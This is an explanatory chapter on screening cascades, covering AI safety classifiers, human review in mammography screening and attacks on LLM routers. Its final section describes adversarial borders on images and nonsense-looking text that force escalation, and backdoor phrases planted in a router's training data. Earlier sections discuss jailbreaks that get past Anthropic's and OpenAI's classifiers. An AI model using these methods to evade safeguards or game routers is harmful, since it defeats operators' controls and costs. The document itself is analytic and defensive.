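A stage's recall is the share of harmful exchanges that it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless exchanges that it flags. In a simple cascade, the system blocks an exchange only if both stages flag it. So

overall recall = first-stage recall × second-stage recall on the harmful exchanges it receives

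and the false-alarm rates multiply in the same way.

Suppose the first stage flags 98% of harmful exchanges and the second flags 90% of the harmful ones it receives. The overall recall is 0.98 × 0.90 = 0.882. If the first stage also flags 5% of harmless exchanges and the second flags 2% of the harmless ones it receives, the overall false-alarm rate is 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001, or 0.1%. The table applies these rates to a million exchanges, of which 1,000 are harmful.

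| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| All exchanges | 1,000 | 999,000 |
| Escalated | 980 | 49,950 |
| Blocked | 882 | 999 |

The cascade misses 118 harmful exchanges, 20 at the first stage and 98 at the second. A perfect second stage would catch the 98 but not the 20, which never reach it, so the first stage limits overall recall to 0.98. If the first stage had a recall of only 0.80, the cascade would miss at least 200. In the original example, the developer would gain more by improving the second stage, because most of the misses happen there.

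A system that scores an answer while the model is writing it has more than one chance to catch harm. Anthropic's probe misses a harmful exchange only if the score stays below the threshold from start to finish.

Even with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, more than half of the exchanges the cascade blocks are harmless, because harmless exchanges are so common. If only 10 exchanges in a million were harmful, the cascade would block about 9 of them, along with about 1,000 harmless ones.

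Software faults also cause misses. Cunningham and colleagues found during testing that infrastructure bugs can act as jailbreaks. If a bug lets a random 1% of exchanges skip the screening, overall recall falls only from 0.882 to 0.873, but recall is zero for someone who knows how to trigger the bug.

### When both stages make the same mistakes

The formula uses the second stage's recall on the harmful exchanges that the first stage escalates. A developer who tests each stage separately instead measures the second stage's recall on all harmful exchanges in the test. Multiplying the two separately measured recalls is correct only if the second stage has the same recall on harmful exchanges that the first stage escalates as on those it misses.

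Suppose that out of 1,000 harmful exchanges, the first stage alone would flag 980 and the second alone would flag 900. Multiplying the two recalls gives an estimate of 882 caught by the cascade. The actual number is 900 if the second stage would also miss all 20 that the first misses, and 880 if it would catch all 20. This range is narrow because both recalls are high. If both were 0.70, multiplying would give 0.49, but the cascade's true recall could be anywhere from 0.40 to 0.70.

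Shared false alarms can make a much bigger difference. Suppose that out of 100,000 harmless exchanges, the first stage alone would flag 5,000 and the second alone would flag 2,000. If their mistakes are unrelated, both stages flag about 100 exchanges, and the cascade blocks only those. If the first stage flags everything that the second does, the cascade blocks 2,000, 20 times as many. Some overlap beyond chance is likely, because a toxicology student's questions can look dangerous to both classifiers.

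Average recall can also hide a kind of exchange that both stages handle badly. In the next example, 900 of the 1,000 harmful exchanges are plainly worded and 100 are disguised. Within each group, the two stages' misses are unrelated.

| Harmful exchanges caught | Plain (900) | Disguised (100) | All (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 900 | 80 | 980 |
| Second stage alone | 855 | 45 | 900 |
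| Cascade | 855 | 36 | 891 |

The cascade catches 89.1% of all harmful exchanges, close to the 88.2% expected from multiplication. But it catches only 36% of the disguised ones, and a person who wants to get past it can disguise every harmful exchange.

Cunningham and colleagues looked for this kind of overlap in about 7,000 red-teaming exchanges. The Haiku-based classifier's ranking of the exchanges was less similar to the probe's than to the smaller classifier's, which suggests that the probe picks up different signs of harm. Combining the probe with the Haiku-based classifier let fewer attacks through than using either alone. The comparison slightly favours the combination because the researchers chose its weights using the test data, although equal weights did almost as well. Since the exchanges were all attempted attacks, the result doesn't show how often the two stages share false alarms.

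### What Anthropic measured

Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems. The first is Anthropic's own implementation of the earlier design.

| System | Compute, relative to the first system | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-teaming queries | Production refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
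| Two-classifier cascade | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

Everyone who wrote the paper works at Anthropic, which also organised the red-teaming and offered outside participants up to $35,000 for successful attacks. The 3.5% is a share of the compute the earlier safeguard used, not of the compute used to run Claude. Anthropic says the added compute is roughly 1% for Claude Opus 4 traffic, compared with 23.7% for the first version of its classifiers.

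The size of the drop in refusals depends on the baseline. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% for the first version to 0.05%. From the 0.073% in the table, the drop is about a third, and both intermediate systems refused less than the final one. Anthropic also describes the 0.05% as a refusal rate on harmless queries, while the paper defines it as the share of all queries refused, which includes any harmful queries the system was right to refuse.

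In the red-teaming, a high-risk vulnerability was an attack that got the system to answer more than five of eight target questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Over an estimated 1,736 hours, participants found one such attack on the final system, after 30 hours of work. No attack got it to answer all eight in that much detail.

This is a good result, but the counts are too small to rank the systems reliably. If the final system were exactly as vulnerable per query as the earliest one, a split at least as favourable as 1 to 13 would occur about 15% of the time. Anthropic also changed the rewards and replaced half of the questions between campaigns. And failing to find a universal jailbreak in such a programme doesn't show that none exists. The programme found none for the two-classifier cascade either, but experts working outside it did, with substantial effort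 and automated tools.

The number of vulnerabilities per query also doesn't measure the miss rate, since someone who finds a working attack can reuse it many times. Cunningham and colleagues don't report recall on real traffic. To estimate it, Anthropic would have to check a random sample of the 94.5% of exchanges that the probe cleared.

### Escalating by topic

The first stage of a screening cascade can check for a topic rather than for harm. OpenAI's 2025 system card for ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and use other tools, describes a fast classifier that checks only whether content is about biology. If it is, a reasoning model assigns the response to a category of biological threat, if any applies, and determines whether the user may see it. The cascade scans user messages, calls to external tools and final answers.

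A topic is usually easier to recognise than an intention. A request for dangerous help may sound innocent but is often still recognisably about biology. The drawback of screening by topic is that ordinary biology homework also goes to the second stage, so the second stage's workload depends on how much of the traffic is about biology.

OpenAI set the first threshold to catch at least 95% of biology-related content, and the classifier's measured recall was 0.960. The reasoning monitor had a recall of 0.838 on a deliberately difficult set, which included jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed. The product of the two recalls, 0.80, has no useful meaning because the first was measured on biology content in a test resembling ordinary traffic, most of it presumably harmless, and the second on harmful content in the difficult set.

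OpenAI accepted many false alarms to get this recall. About 35% of the monitor's flags on the difficult set were wrong. The card also reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found seven universal attacks that worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent. OpenAI says it patched all seven.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a later version of the cascade, which covers chemistry and cybersecurity as well as biology. The first stage now has several topic classifiers, some of which read the model's activations, and a flag from any one of them triggers escalation. Adding a classifier therefore improves recall only if it catches harmful content that the others miss. Two classifiers that each have a recall of 0.96 have a combined recall of 0.96 if they miss the same content and 1 if their misses never overlap. For higher-risk uses, activation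 classifiers can also pause an answer partway through while a separate check runs. If the check finds no harm, the answer resumes, so a false alarm only delays it briefly.

OpenAI tests these two stages together, so it does not need to multiply their separate recalls. The test set contains borderline conversations from real traffic, cases OpenAI's investigators want the system to catch, and synthetic examples.

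The card also includes an outside test by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. With its safeguards on, Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But it also refused 4.7% of benign requests, up from 1%. These results don't measure the cascade alone, because the model can also refuse requests by itself.

### Escalating when the probe is unsure

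*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a third design, which Google DeepMind researchers tested on prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks. A probe scores each prompt, and the cascade clears prompts that score below a lower threshold, flags those that score above an upper one, and sends the rest to a language model. Like a quality cascade, it escalates when the first stage is unsure. The language model doesn't review prompts that the probe clears or flags, so the probe's mistakes can be final whether it clears a harmful prompt or flags a harmless one. The upper threshold therefore has to be high enough that few harmless prompts exceed it.

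When the cascade sent 8% of the prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, it had a lower error rate than either the probe or Flash alone, although the uncertainty ranges were wide. Kramár and colleagues weighted false alarms on ordinary prompts ten times as heavily as missed attacks in this error rate. The probe's weighted error rate was 2.6% and Flash's was 2.0%, but both missed a much higher percentage of attacks.

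| Share of attacks missed | Probe alone | Gemini 2.5 Flash alone |
|---|---|---|
| Short prompts | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Very long prompts | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Conversations with several turns | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Requests rewritten as stories | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The probe's misses in this table come from using a single threshold. In the cascade, Flash would catch some of them, but only those the probe scored between the two thresholds.

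The design of the first stage matters a lot for long prompts. The simplest probe in the study averages its score over every token. It missed 99.1% of attacks placed among large amounts of computer code, because a short harmful request barely changes an average over so much text. The probe in the table instead uses the highest weighted average over any ten neighbouring tokens, and it missed 3.0%. A cascade with the simplest probe as its first stage would probably clear nearly all of these attacks.

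These results come from research datasets and are not miss rates for Gemini users, although Google has used the findings in probes it now runs on Gemini. Kramár and colleagues also say their methods don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

### Sending flagged requests to a weaker model

A system can also send a flagged request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a version in which the user makes this choice. The cybersecurity safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on previous models, but they also cause trouble for harmless users. ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding tool Codex therefore let users easily retry prompts on less capable models.

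A fallback model reduces the damage from false alarms, so the developer can flag more requests. Suppose that answering a harmful request causes a loss of 1,000 units, refusing a harmless one causes a loss of 5, and giving a harmless user the fallback model's weaker answer causes a loss of 1. By the same comparison of expected losses as for the scam messages, refusing a request is better than answering it normally once the probability q that it is harmful exceeds about 0.5%. If the fallback model can't do any harm, using it is better than answering normally once q exceeds about 0.1%.

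The calculation changes if the weaker model can still help an attacker. If it does half as much harm as the stronger model, the expected loss from using it is 500q + (1 − q). Using it is then the best choice only when q is between about 0.2% and 0.8%, and above that range the system should refuse. OpenAI treats all three GPT-5.6 models, including the two cheaper ones, as having High capability in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, so a fallback to either cheaper model would still need its own safeguards.

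## Human reviewers as the second stage

When the second stage is a person, the operator can't easily add capacity on a busy day. People also get tired, differ in skill, and may judge a case differently once they know the score that sent it to them. The best evidence on how this works in practice comes from breast cancer screening, where a Swedish trial used an AI score to decide how many radiologists would read each mammogram.

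### One reader or two

European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every screening mammogram. The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) randomly assigned 105,934 women either to this standard or to a procedure in which an AI system first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists saw the score and, for scores of 8 or more, marks on suspicious areas, so the trial tested the routing and this extra help together.

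The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening didn't detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last scheduled one. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the final results:

| | AI-supported reading | Two readers, no AI |
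|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial set out to show that AI-supported reading would lead to at most 20% more interval cancers. The ratio between the groups was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so an increase of more than 18% is unlikely, but the trial didn't establish a decrease. The rise in sensitivity is better supported (p = 0.031), though it appeared for invasive cancers but not for in situ cancers, which haven't spread into surrounding tissue.

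An earlier safety analysis of the first 80,033 women, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, shows how the score divided the work:

| Risk score | Women | Readers | Cancers found | Women per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | One | 6 | About 5,000 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | One | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | Two | 208 | 14 |

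In the AI-supported group, 85% of the cancers that readers found were in the 7% of women with the highest scores. This group had 44.3% fewer readings than the other group. Lång and colleagues estimate that this would save one radiologist 4.6 months of work at 50 readings an hour, but they didn't measure the time saved. If the mammograms that still get two readers are the slowest to read, the real saving is smaller.

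### Better averages and safe omissions

Score-based routing can improve average outcomes even when some of the cases it withholds from human reviewers needed their attention. Suppose a new procedure finds 40 more cancers among women with high scores but misses 10 cancers among women with low scores that a second reader would have found. The procedure finds 30 more cancers overall, but the ten women whose cancers it missed are worse off.

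MASAI is good evidence about average outcomes. It is only indirect evidence about the cases withheld from a second reader, because at least one radiologist read every mammogram, and the AI's marks may have helped that radiologist catch some of the cancers a second reader would have caught. A direct test would compare interval cancers among low-scoring women in both groups, but the AI system wasn't run on the control group's mammograms. The team planned to keep the images for reanalysis with newer algorithms, which could eventually make this comparison possible.

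*Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* applied an AI system to old mammograms from Norway's screening programme that two radiologists had already read. If the programme had withheld the 70% with the lowest scores from radiologists, it would have missed 107 of the 5,977 cancers that screening found (1.8%), or about one for every 6,650 mammograms withheld. The same 70% also contained 625 of the 1,812 interval cancers (34.5%). The two radiologists hadn't caught those either, so withholding the mammograms would not have changed the result for these women. But a low score is much weaker evidence against cancers that radiologists also find hard to detect.

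The best-known early method for dividing such cases between an AI system and clinicians is Google's CoDoC, described in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral to clinicians* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2023). CoDoC uses past AI scores, clinicians' opinions and true diagnoses to learn the score ranges in which the AI system should decide and those in which a clinician should. In a simulation on past British mammograms, it produced 25% fewer false positives than double reading at the same rate of missed cancers, with 66% less work for clinicians. Because the simulation used old records, it measured average performance for clinicians whose behaviour the routing couldn't affect.

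In a later trial during actual screening, Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues (2026), in *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis*, applied two strategies in parallel to 31,301 women. One was standard double reading, and in the other, radiologists did not read mammograms that the AI system classed as low-risk. According to Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, radiologists read only about a third of the mammograms under the AI strategy, which detected 15% more cancers but also recalled nearly 15% more women for further tests. Radiologists doing the standard double reading also saw the mammograms that the AI strategy withheld, so they could find cancers in them. Only later follow-up can reveal cancers that both strategies missed.

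*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* describes a British study in which the routine readers couldn't see the AI system's opinion. The study modelled several ways of replacing one of the two readers for some women. One would have reduced the workload by 44% and missed one cancer that routine reading found. Another would have reduced it by 37% and missed none. These results are relevant to the withheld cases, but a difference of one cancer could easily be chance.

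A cut-off that was safe on past cases can become unsafe on new ones. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* evaluated Google's mammography system in Britain's National Health Service. In a simulation on past cases, replacing the second reader with the system reduced reading time by 32% and raised detection by 17.7%. The team then ran the system on 9,266 new cases at 12 sites, without letting it affect care, and had to recalibrate the thresholds because of a distribution shift.

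Combining the results of these studies can mislead. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* pools MASAI with a study in which AI replaced one of two radiologists and a Korean study in which AI assisted a single reader. The pooled detection rate is 1.13 times the standard rate, but the review advises against using this number because the three studies tested different changes.

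### Queues and quotas

Small increases in escalations can cause long delays when reviewers are nearly fully occupied. Suppose a reviewer finishes 20 cases an hour on average. In the simplest queueing model, where cases arrive at random and review times vary, the average time from arrival to decision in hours is

1 / (20 − cases arriving per hour)

The average delay is 30 minutes when 18 cases arrive an hour and five hours when 19.8 do. This 10% increase in arrivals makes the delay ten times as long, whether the extra cases are genuine or decoys. The reviewer can work faster to keep up, but will probably make more mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' diagnoses, notes that vigilance declines with fatigue, interruptions and heavy caseloads.

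Quotas also change the best deferral rule. The form of learning to defer that Montreuil and colleagues study assigns each case separately to the expert most likely to be right. This stops working when the best expert has no time left. Suppose an insurer has two claims and two reviewers, each with time for one claim. The table gives each reviewer's chance of deciding each claim correctly.

| Claim | Model | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
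|---|---|---|---|
| Storm damage | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Stolen jewellery | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.60 |

The ordinary rule sends both claims to reviewer A. If A takes the storm claim because it arrived first and B takes the jewellery claim, the expected number of correct decisions is 0.95 + 0.60 = 1.55. Swapping the claims raises the expected number to 0.90 + 0.95 = 1.85, because A's advantage over B is much larger for jewellery.

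A system can find this assignment by putting a price on each reviewer's time:

value of a review = chance the reviewer is right − chance the model is right − price of the reviewer's time

With a penalty of 0.10 for A and zero for B, the storm claim is worth 0.35 with A and 0.40 with B, so it goes to B. The jewellery claim is worth 0.35 with A and 0.10 with B, so it goes to A. The penalty works like the escalation penalty c in the earlier rule, except that each reviewer has a separate one, which rises until the cases sent to that reviewer fit the quota. When claims arrive one at a time, the system has to estimate which claims will come later in the day, and may hold a place with A open in case a harder one arrives.

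Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) tested this kind of joint assignment on fraud detection in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*. Their method estimates how likely each analyst is to make a mistake on a case, then assigns cases to minimize the total cost of errors without exceeding any analyst's workload limit. With teams of nine simulated analysts, it reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average compared with simpler methods. This is evidence that joint assignment improves average outcomes, but the study doesn't establish that the cases no analyst saw were safe to withhold. Because the analysts were simulated, it also doesn't show how real ones cope with a long shift.

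Mozannar and Sontag describe how content moderation commonly uses an algorithm to filter out posts that are easily recognised as inappropriate, while moderators screen the rest. *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation* (Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues, 2021) compared two ways to use a limited number of moderator decisions. Sending moderators the comments on which the model was least certain consistently gave better results than sending those with the highest toxicity scores. If the model can remove a plainly abusive comment itself, a moderator's time is better spent on a borderline one. This result is also an average, and the measures assume that the moderator is always right.

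Learning to defer has a related weakness with real reviewers. Mozannar and Sontag train on samples of an expert's past decisions and assume that the expert will decide new cases the same way. If those decisions came from reviewers who had plenty of time and saw no score, the system will overestimate how well they do when they are hurried or influenced by a score.

### Reviewers who see the score

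A reviewer can reasonably take the score into account. Suppose a shadow on a mammogram is 20 times as likely to appear if a woman has cancer as if she doesn't. Among women with a cancer rate of one in 5,000, the shadow raises the chance of cancer to only about 0.4%. Among women with a rate of one in 14, it raises the chance to about 61%. A radiologist who knows the score should therefore recall more women in the second group. But if the AI system gave a high score because of the same shadow, this calculation counts the shadow twice and the radiologist becomes too confident.

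Lång and colleagues showed radiologists the score to take advantage of this influence. They expected that knowing the risk would reduce false alarms among low-scoring women and missed cancers among high-scoring ones. The false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups, which is reassuring. But MASAI can't show whether hiding the score would have worked better, because no group had AI routing with hidden scores.

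Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard evidence against it. Sánchez reviews an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists chose the correct rating.

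| Experience | When the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced radiologists did better, but even the most experienced group gave the correct rating less than half the time when the system's suggestion was wrong. The effect is probably a different size in real screening, because real systems make far fewer mistakes than the one in the study and the radiologists knew that no patient depended on their answers.

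A missing warning can also mislead reviewers, which matters more when a cascade wrongly gives a harmful case a low score. In a second study that Sánchez describes, ten British screening readers examined 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts. On cancers the AI system missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors, but it suggests readers look less carefully where the system marked nothing.

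Reading times in routine use fit this explanation. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* found that radiologists in Germany's screening programme spent a median of 16 seconds on mammograms that the AI system had tagged as normal and 30 seconds on others. Some of this difference is probably harmless, since normal mammograms should be easier to read. But if the system wrongly tags a mammogram as normal, the woman may get less attention from the radiologist and also miss out on a second reader.

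Hiding the score from reviewers keeps their opinions more independent. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the ScreenTrustCAD study, in which radiologists didn't see the AI result. A high enough AI score still sent a mammogram to a consensus meeting, even if neither radiologist had selected it. Hiding the score is harder in a screening cascade that sends reviewers only suspicious cases, because reviewers can infer a high score from receiving a case. The operator can make this inference less reliable by mixing in some cases that the first stage cleared.

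Adding a second human reviewer doesn't guarantee an independent judgment either. In MASAI, the second radiologist could see the first one's assessment, as is usual in that region. Sánchez cites an experiment in which wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether the researchers attributed it to an AI system or to a human expert.

### Does a human in the loop make a system safe?

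Operators often defend an automated system by saying that there is a human in the loop. As an argument for safety, this needs at least four premises:

1. The cases in which the first stage would cause harm reach a reviewer.
2. They arrive while the reviewer can still prevent the harm.
3. The reviewer is able to recognise the first stage's mistake.
4. The reviewer is willing to overrule it and has the authority to do so.

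If all four conditions held in every case, the reviewer would prevent all the harm the first stage would otherwise cause. In practice, each holds only some of the time. If each held for 90% of the harmful cases that satisfied the previous ones, the reviewer would prevent about 66% of the harm (0.9⁴).

In MASAI, 85% of the cancers found were among the 7% of women whose mammograms had two readers, which supports the premise that the right cases get a second reading. The Norwegian interval cancers are evidence against the premise that the right cases reach a human if no one reads the low-scoring mammograms. A sepsis alert adopted by hundreds of American hospitals is stronger evidence against it. An independent test on 38,455 hospital stays, which Sánchez also reviews, found that the alert missed two thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. A doctor who handled every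 alert perfectly would still have received no warning for most patients with sepsis, and could not have discovered this from individual alerts.

Whether cases reach a human reviewer in time depends on the task. A mammogram can wait for a radiologist, but if a messaging service delivers a suspected scam before anyone has reviewed it, the review may come too late to protect the recipient. Automation can speed up human decisions. In a trial of 243 patients at four American stroke centres, software that detected blocked arteries on scans and alerted the team through a group message shortened the time to treatment by about 11 minutes. The trial wasn't large enough to show whether the patients recovered better. The alerts also didn't have to compete with a long queue of less urgent cases, which is the usual reason human review comes too late.

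Reviewers can be relied on more to spot mistakes when checking is quick. A radiologist can look at the area that the software marked, but checking a written diagnosis may take as much reasoning as making one. In one trial of 50 doctors working through complex cases, those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so the doctors evidently didn't take full advantage of it. The trial didn't establish why, but they may have been unable to tell when its advice was better than their own judgement. Training may not solve this. In another trial, 44 doctors had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, and those who received deliberately flawed suggestions still reasoned less accurately than those who received unmodified ones. The trial had no untrained group, so we can't tell from it how much the course helped.

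Routine use of AI may also weaken the skill a reviewer needs. At four Polish endoscopy centres, experienced doctors found precancerous growths called adenomas in 28.4% of colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before AI assistance became routine. In the three months afterwards, the rate in colonoscopies without AI fell to 22.4%. A change in the patients or the season could explain some of the drop, so the evidence of lost skill is still tentative.

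The experiment with wrong mammogram suggestions gives reason to doubt that radiologists will overrule the system, but in MASAI they often did. The trial told radiologists to recall women in the top 1% of risk scores unless the finding was an obvious false positive. They recalled only 189 of the 490 women flagged this way, and 136 of those recalled had cancer. They therefore rejected most of the system's warnings, even under instructions that favoured accepting them. This is good evidence that radiologists would overrule a false alarm, but weaker evidence that they would overrule a wrongly reassuring score, since a radiologist who expects one cancer in 5,000 mammograms has little reason to look again.

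## Inputs that force escalation

Cascades ration large models and human reviewers because they are expensive, so a person who wants one of them has a reason to make the first stage report low confidence. At the prices used earlier, a support service that escalates 15% of its questions pays an average of 4 units per question, so it might charge 6. A customer who forces escalation every time pays 6 units for each answer, while the service pays 21. *Rerouting LLM Routers* (Shafran, Schuster and colleagues, 2025) calls this arbitrage, because the customer gets the expensive model for less than the price of using it directly.

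Attackers who only want to run up the operator's bill or slow the service can send any input that lowers the small model's confidence. Their task is easier than that of a customer who wants a better answer, because the customer must also keep the question readable for the large model.

The idea is older than cascades of language models. An early-exit network is a single neural network that can stop and answer at several points. It stops once its confidence is high enough, so an easy image exits early and a hard one passes through every layer. By the early 2020s, researchers had shown that small changes to an image could keep confidence low at each exit, so the network did nearly all of its computation even on an easy image. These slowdown attacks only waste the operator's time and electricity. In a cascade, the same kind of attack also gets the user an answer from a better model, so ordinary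 users have a motive to try it.

### Altered images in a cascade

Liu and colleagues attacked two cascades that answer multiple-choice questions about images. Each cascade put a small model in front of a large one from the same family, either Google's Gemma 4 or Alibaba's Qwen3-VL. The attacker prepares a patterned border once and can then put it around any image, so attacking another question takes almost no extra work. The picture shrinks slightly to make room for the border, but the large model can still read it.

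The attacker needs to see the small model's token probabilities to prepare the border. This is possible if the model is open, and Liu and colleagues suggest that a related model from the same family could be used instead. The attacker doesn't need to know the cascade's confidence score or threshold, because most confidence scores depend on how much more probability the small model gives some words than others, and the border reduces that difference.

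The table shows the average scores on MMMU, a set of university-level questions with images, for three ways of measuring confidence.

| Confidence score | Gemma, normal | Gemma, altered | Qwen, normal | Qwen, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-token probability | 0.87 | 0.04 | 0.73 | 0.09 |
| Sequence likelihood (per token) | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| Agreement among five runs | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.24 |

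The fall in agreement is larger than it looks. Liu and colleagues measure how many words the five responses share, and they compare each response with itself as well as with the others, so the score can't drop below 0.2. Without the self-comparisons, the overlap between Qwen's responses was about 0.35 on normal images and 0.05 on altered ones, which means the five responses to an altered image had almost no words in common.

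As a result, both cascades sent nearly every altered image to the large model under most of the planned escalation rates, including low ones. Blurring the images instead had little effect. Text asking the small model to question its own answer raised the escalation rate only moderately.

The attacker also got better answers. The next table shows the accuracy of each cascade when the operator had planned to escalate 10% of questions and used answer-token probability as the score.

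| Test set | Questions | Gemma, normal | Gemma, altered | Qwen, normal | Qwen, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMBench | 117 | 74.4% | 89.7% | 80.2% | 88.9% |
| MMMU | 910 | 40.2% | 55.1% | 42.0% | 59.7% |
| ScienceQA | 2,017 | 74.8% | 87.3% | 88.4% | 94.9% |

On the small MMBench test set, Gemma's right answers rose from 87 to 105. If the two results came from separate samples, the 95% confidence interval for the gain would be about 6 to 25 percentage points. Gains were similar on the two larger test sets, so the effect is very unlikely to be due to chance.

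The gain is largest when the cascade rarely escalates. If the operator had planned to escalate half the MMBench questions to the large Gemma model, the attack would have added only four right answers, because most questions that needed the large model would have reached it anyway.

A border prepared on MMBench also worked on the other two test sets. It also worked when the large model came from the other family, since the border only has to mislead the small model. But every test used the same small model the border was prepared on, so the results don't show how well the attack works for someone who has access only to a related model, which would be the usual situation with a closed service.

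The multiple-choice format also helps the attacker. The small model had to write the letter of its answer first, so the answer-token score depended on a single token. Liu and colleagues say that routing may behave differently in deployed systems, with open-ended questions, and in multi-turn conversations.

### Attacks on routers

Shafran and colleagues tried to make questions look hard to four open-source routers by starting every question with a short piece of text that looks like nonsense. Each router was set to send about half of its questions to the more expensive of two models.

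When the attacker had full knowledge of the router, the attack raised the share of questions sent to the expensive model from 43–81% to 88–100%, depending on the router and the test set. Telling the router that a question was complex did not work, although GPT-5's router is designed to respond to such requests.

An outsider usually doesn't know how the router works, so Shafran and colleagues also prepared the text on one router and used it on another. On MMLU, this escalated between 16% and 82% of the questions that the second router would otherwise have sent to the cheap model. The attack is much less reliable for an outsider, but even the lowest rate could be worthwhile for a customer who sends thousands of questions.

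The customer gains more when the two models differ more in accuracy. When the expensive model was a 2023 version of GPT-4, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 62–68% to 85–90%. When the two models scored 66% and 64% on MMLU, forcing the router to choose the better one made little difference.

In *Route to Rome Attack*, Tang, Yan and colleagues (2026) assume an attacker who can see only which model the router picks. The attacker sends 120 questions, trains an imitation of the router on its choices, and uses the imitation to prepare text to add to questions. Collecting the 120 choices cost $0.98. On five open-source routers, the average share of questions sent to expensive models rose by 7 to 49 percentage points, to between 74% and 95%.

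The "attack success rate" in this study counts every question that ends up at an expensive model, including those that would have gone there anyway. On the P2L router, for example, the reported rate was 74%, but 67% of unaltered questions went to an expensive model. An ordinary request for step-by-step reasoning worked just as well on that router.

Both groups also tested commercial services:

| Service | Study | Effect on routing | Effect on cost |
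|---|---|---|---|
| Unify | Shafran and colleagues | Moved 79–91% of the cheap model's questions | 1.7 times |
| NotDiamond | Shafran and colleagues | Moved 15–21% of the cheap model's questions | Not reported |
| OpenRouter | Shafran and colleagues | 9 of 40 added texts moved every question | More than 8 times, for those 9 |
| OpenRouter | Tang and colleagues | Raised the expensive share from 27% to 74% | 2.7 to 2.9 times |

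NotDiamond's result is partly due to the fact that it already sent 82% of ordinary questions to the expensive model. It therefore saved less money than Unify, but an attacker also had less to gain.

Shafran and colleagues ran their tests around November 2024, with models such as GPT-4o and Mixtral 8x7B that newer ones have since replaced, and the services may have changed their routers. The later OpenRouter result is also imprecise, because the service's behavior varied so much between runs. On unaltered GSM8K problems, the expensive share averaged 37% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 53 percentage points.

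Tang and colleagues also tried their attack on the automatic mode of GPT-5, which doesn't reveal its routing decisions. They added text prepared for OpenRouter to 50 questions and had a language model compare the answers with those to the unaltered questions. The judge preferred the answers to the altered questions 64% of the time. If there were no real difference, a split at least this uneven would happen about 6% of the time. The answers to the altered questions also looked more like those of GPT-5's reasoning mode. These results are weak evidence that the router changed its choice, because the added text may have affected the style or length of the answers directly.

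### Backdoors in the router's training data

An attacker can also interfere before the router is deployed. Many routers learn from public ratings, such as those on Chatbot Arena, a website where anyone can submit questions and compare the answers of two models. Lin, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Life-Cycle Routing Vulnerabilities of LLM Router*, simulated an attacker who uses this access to plant a backdoor, a hidden rule that the router follows only when a question contains a particular phrase.

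They added the phrase to 10% of the simple questions in a training set and relabelled those questions as needing the strong model. They also tested a more direct attack, adding text to questions sent to an untampered router without knowing how it worked. The table shows how often each attack sent questions to the strong model.

| How the router decides | Added text | Backdoor phrase |
|---|---|---|
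| Looks up how models did on similar past questions | 30.2% | 0% |
| Learns a compact profile of each question and model | 37.4% | 85.9% |
| Uses a trained language model | 68.8% | 97.9% |

With full knowledge of the third router, the direct attack reached 76.5%. A longer backdoor phrase raised the first router's rate only to 1.3%.

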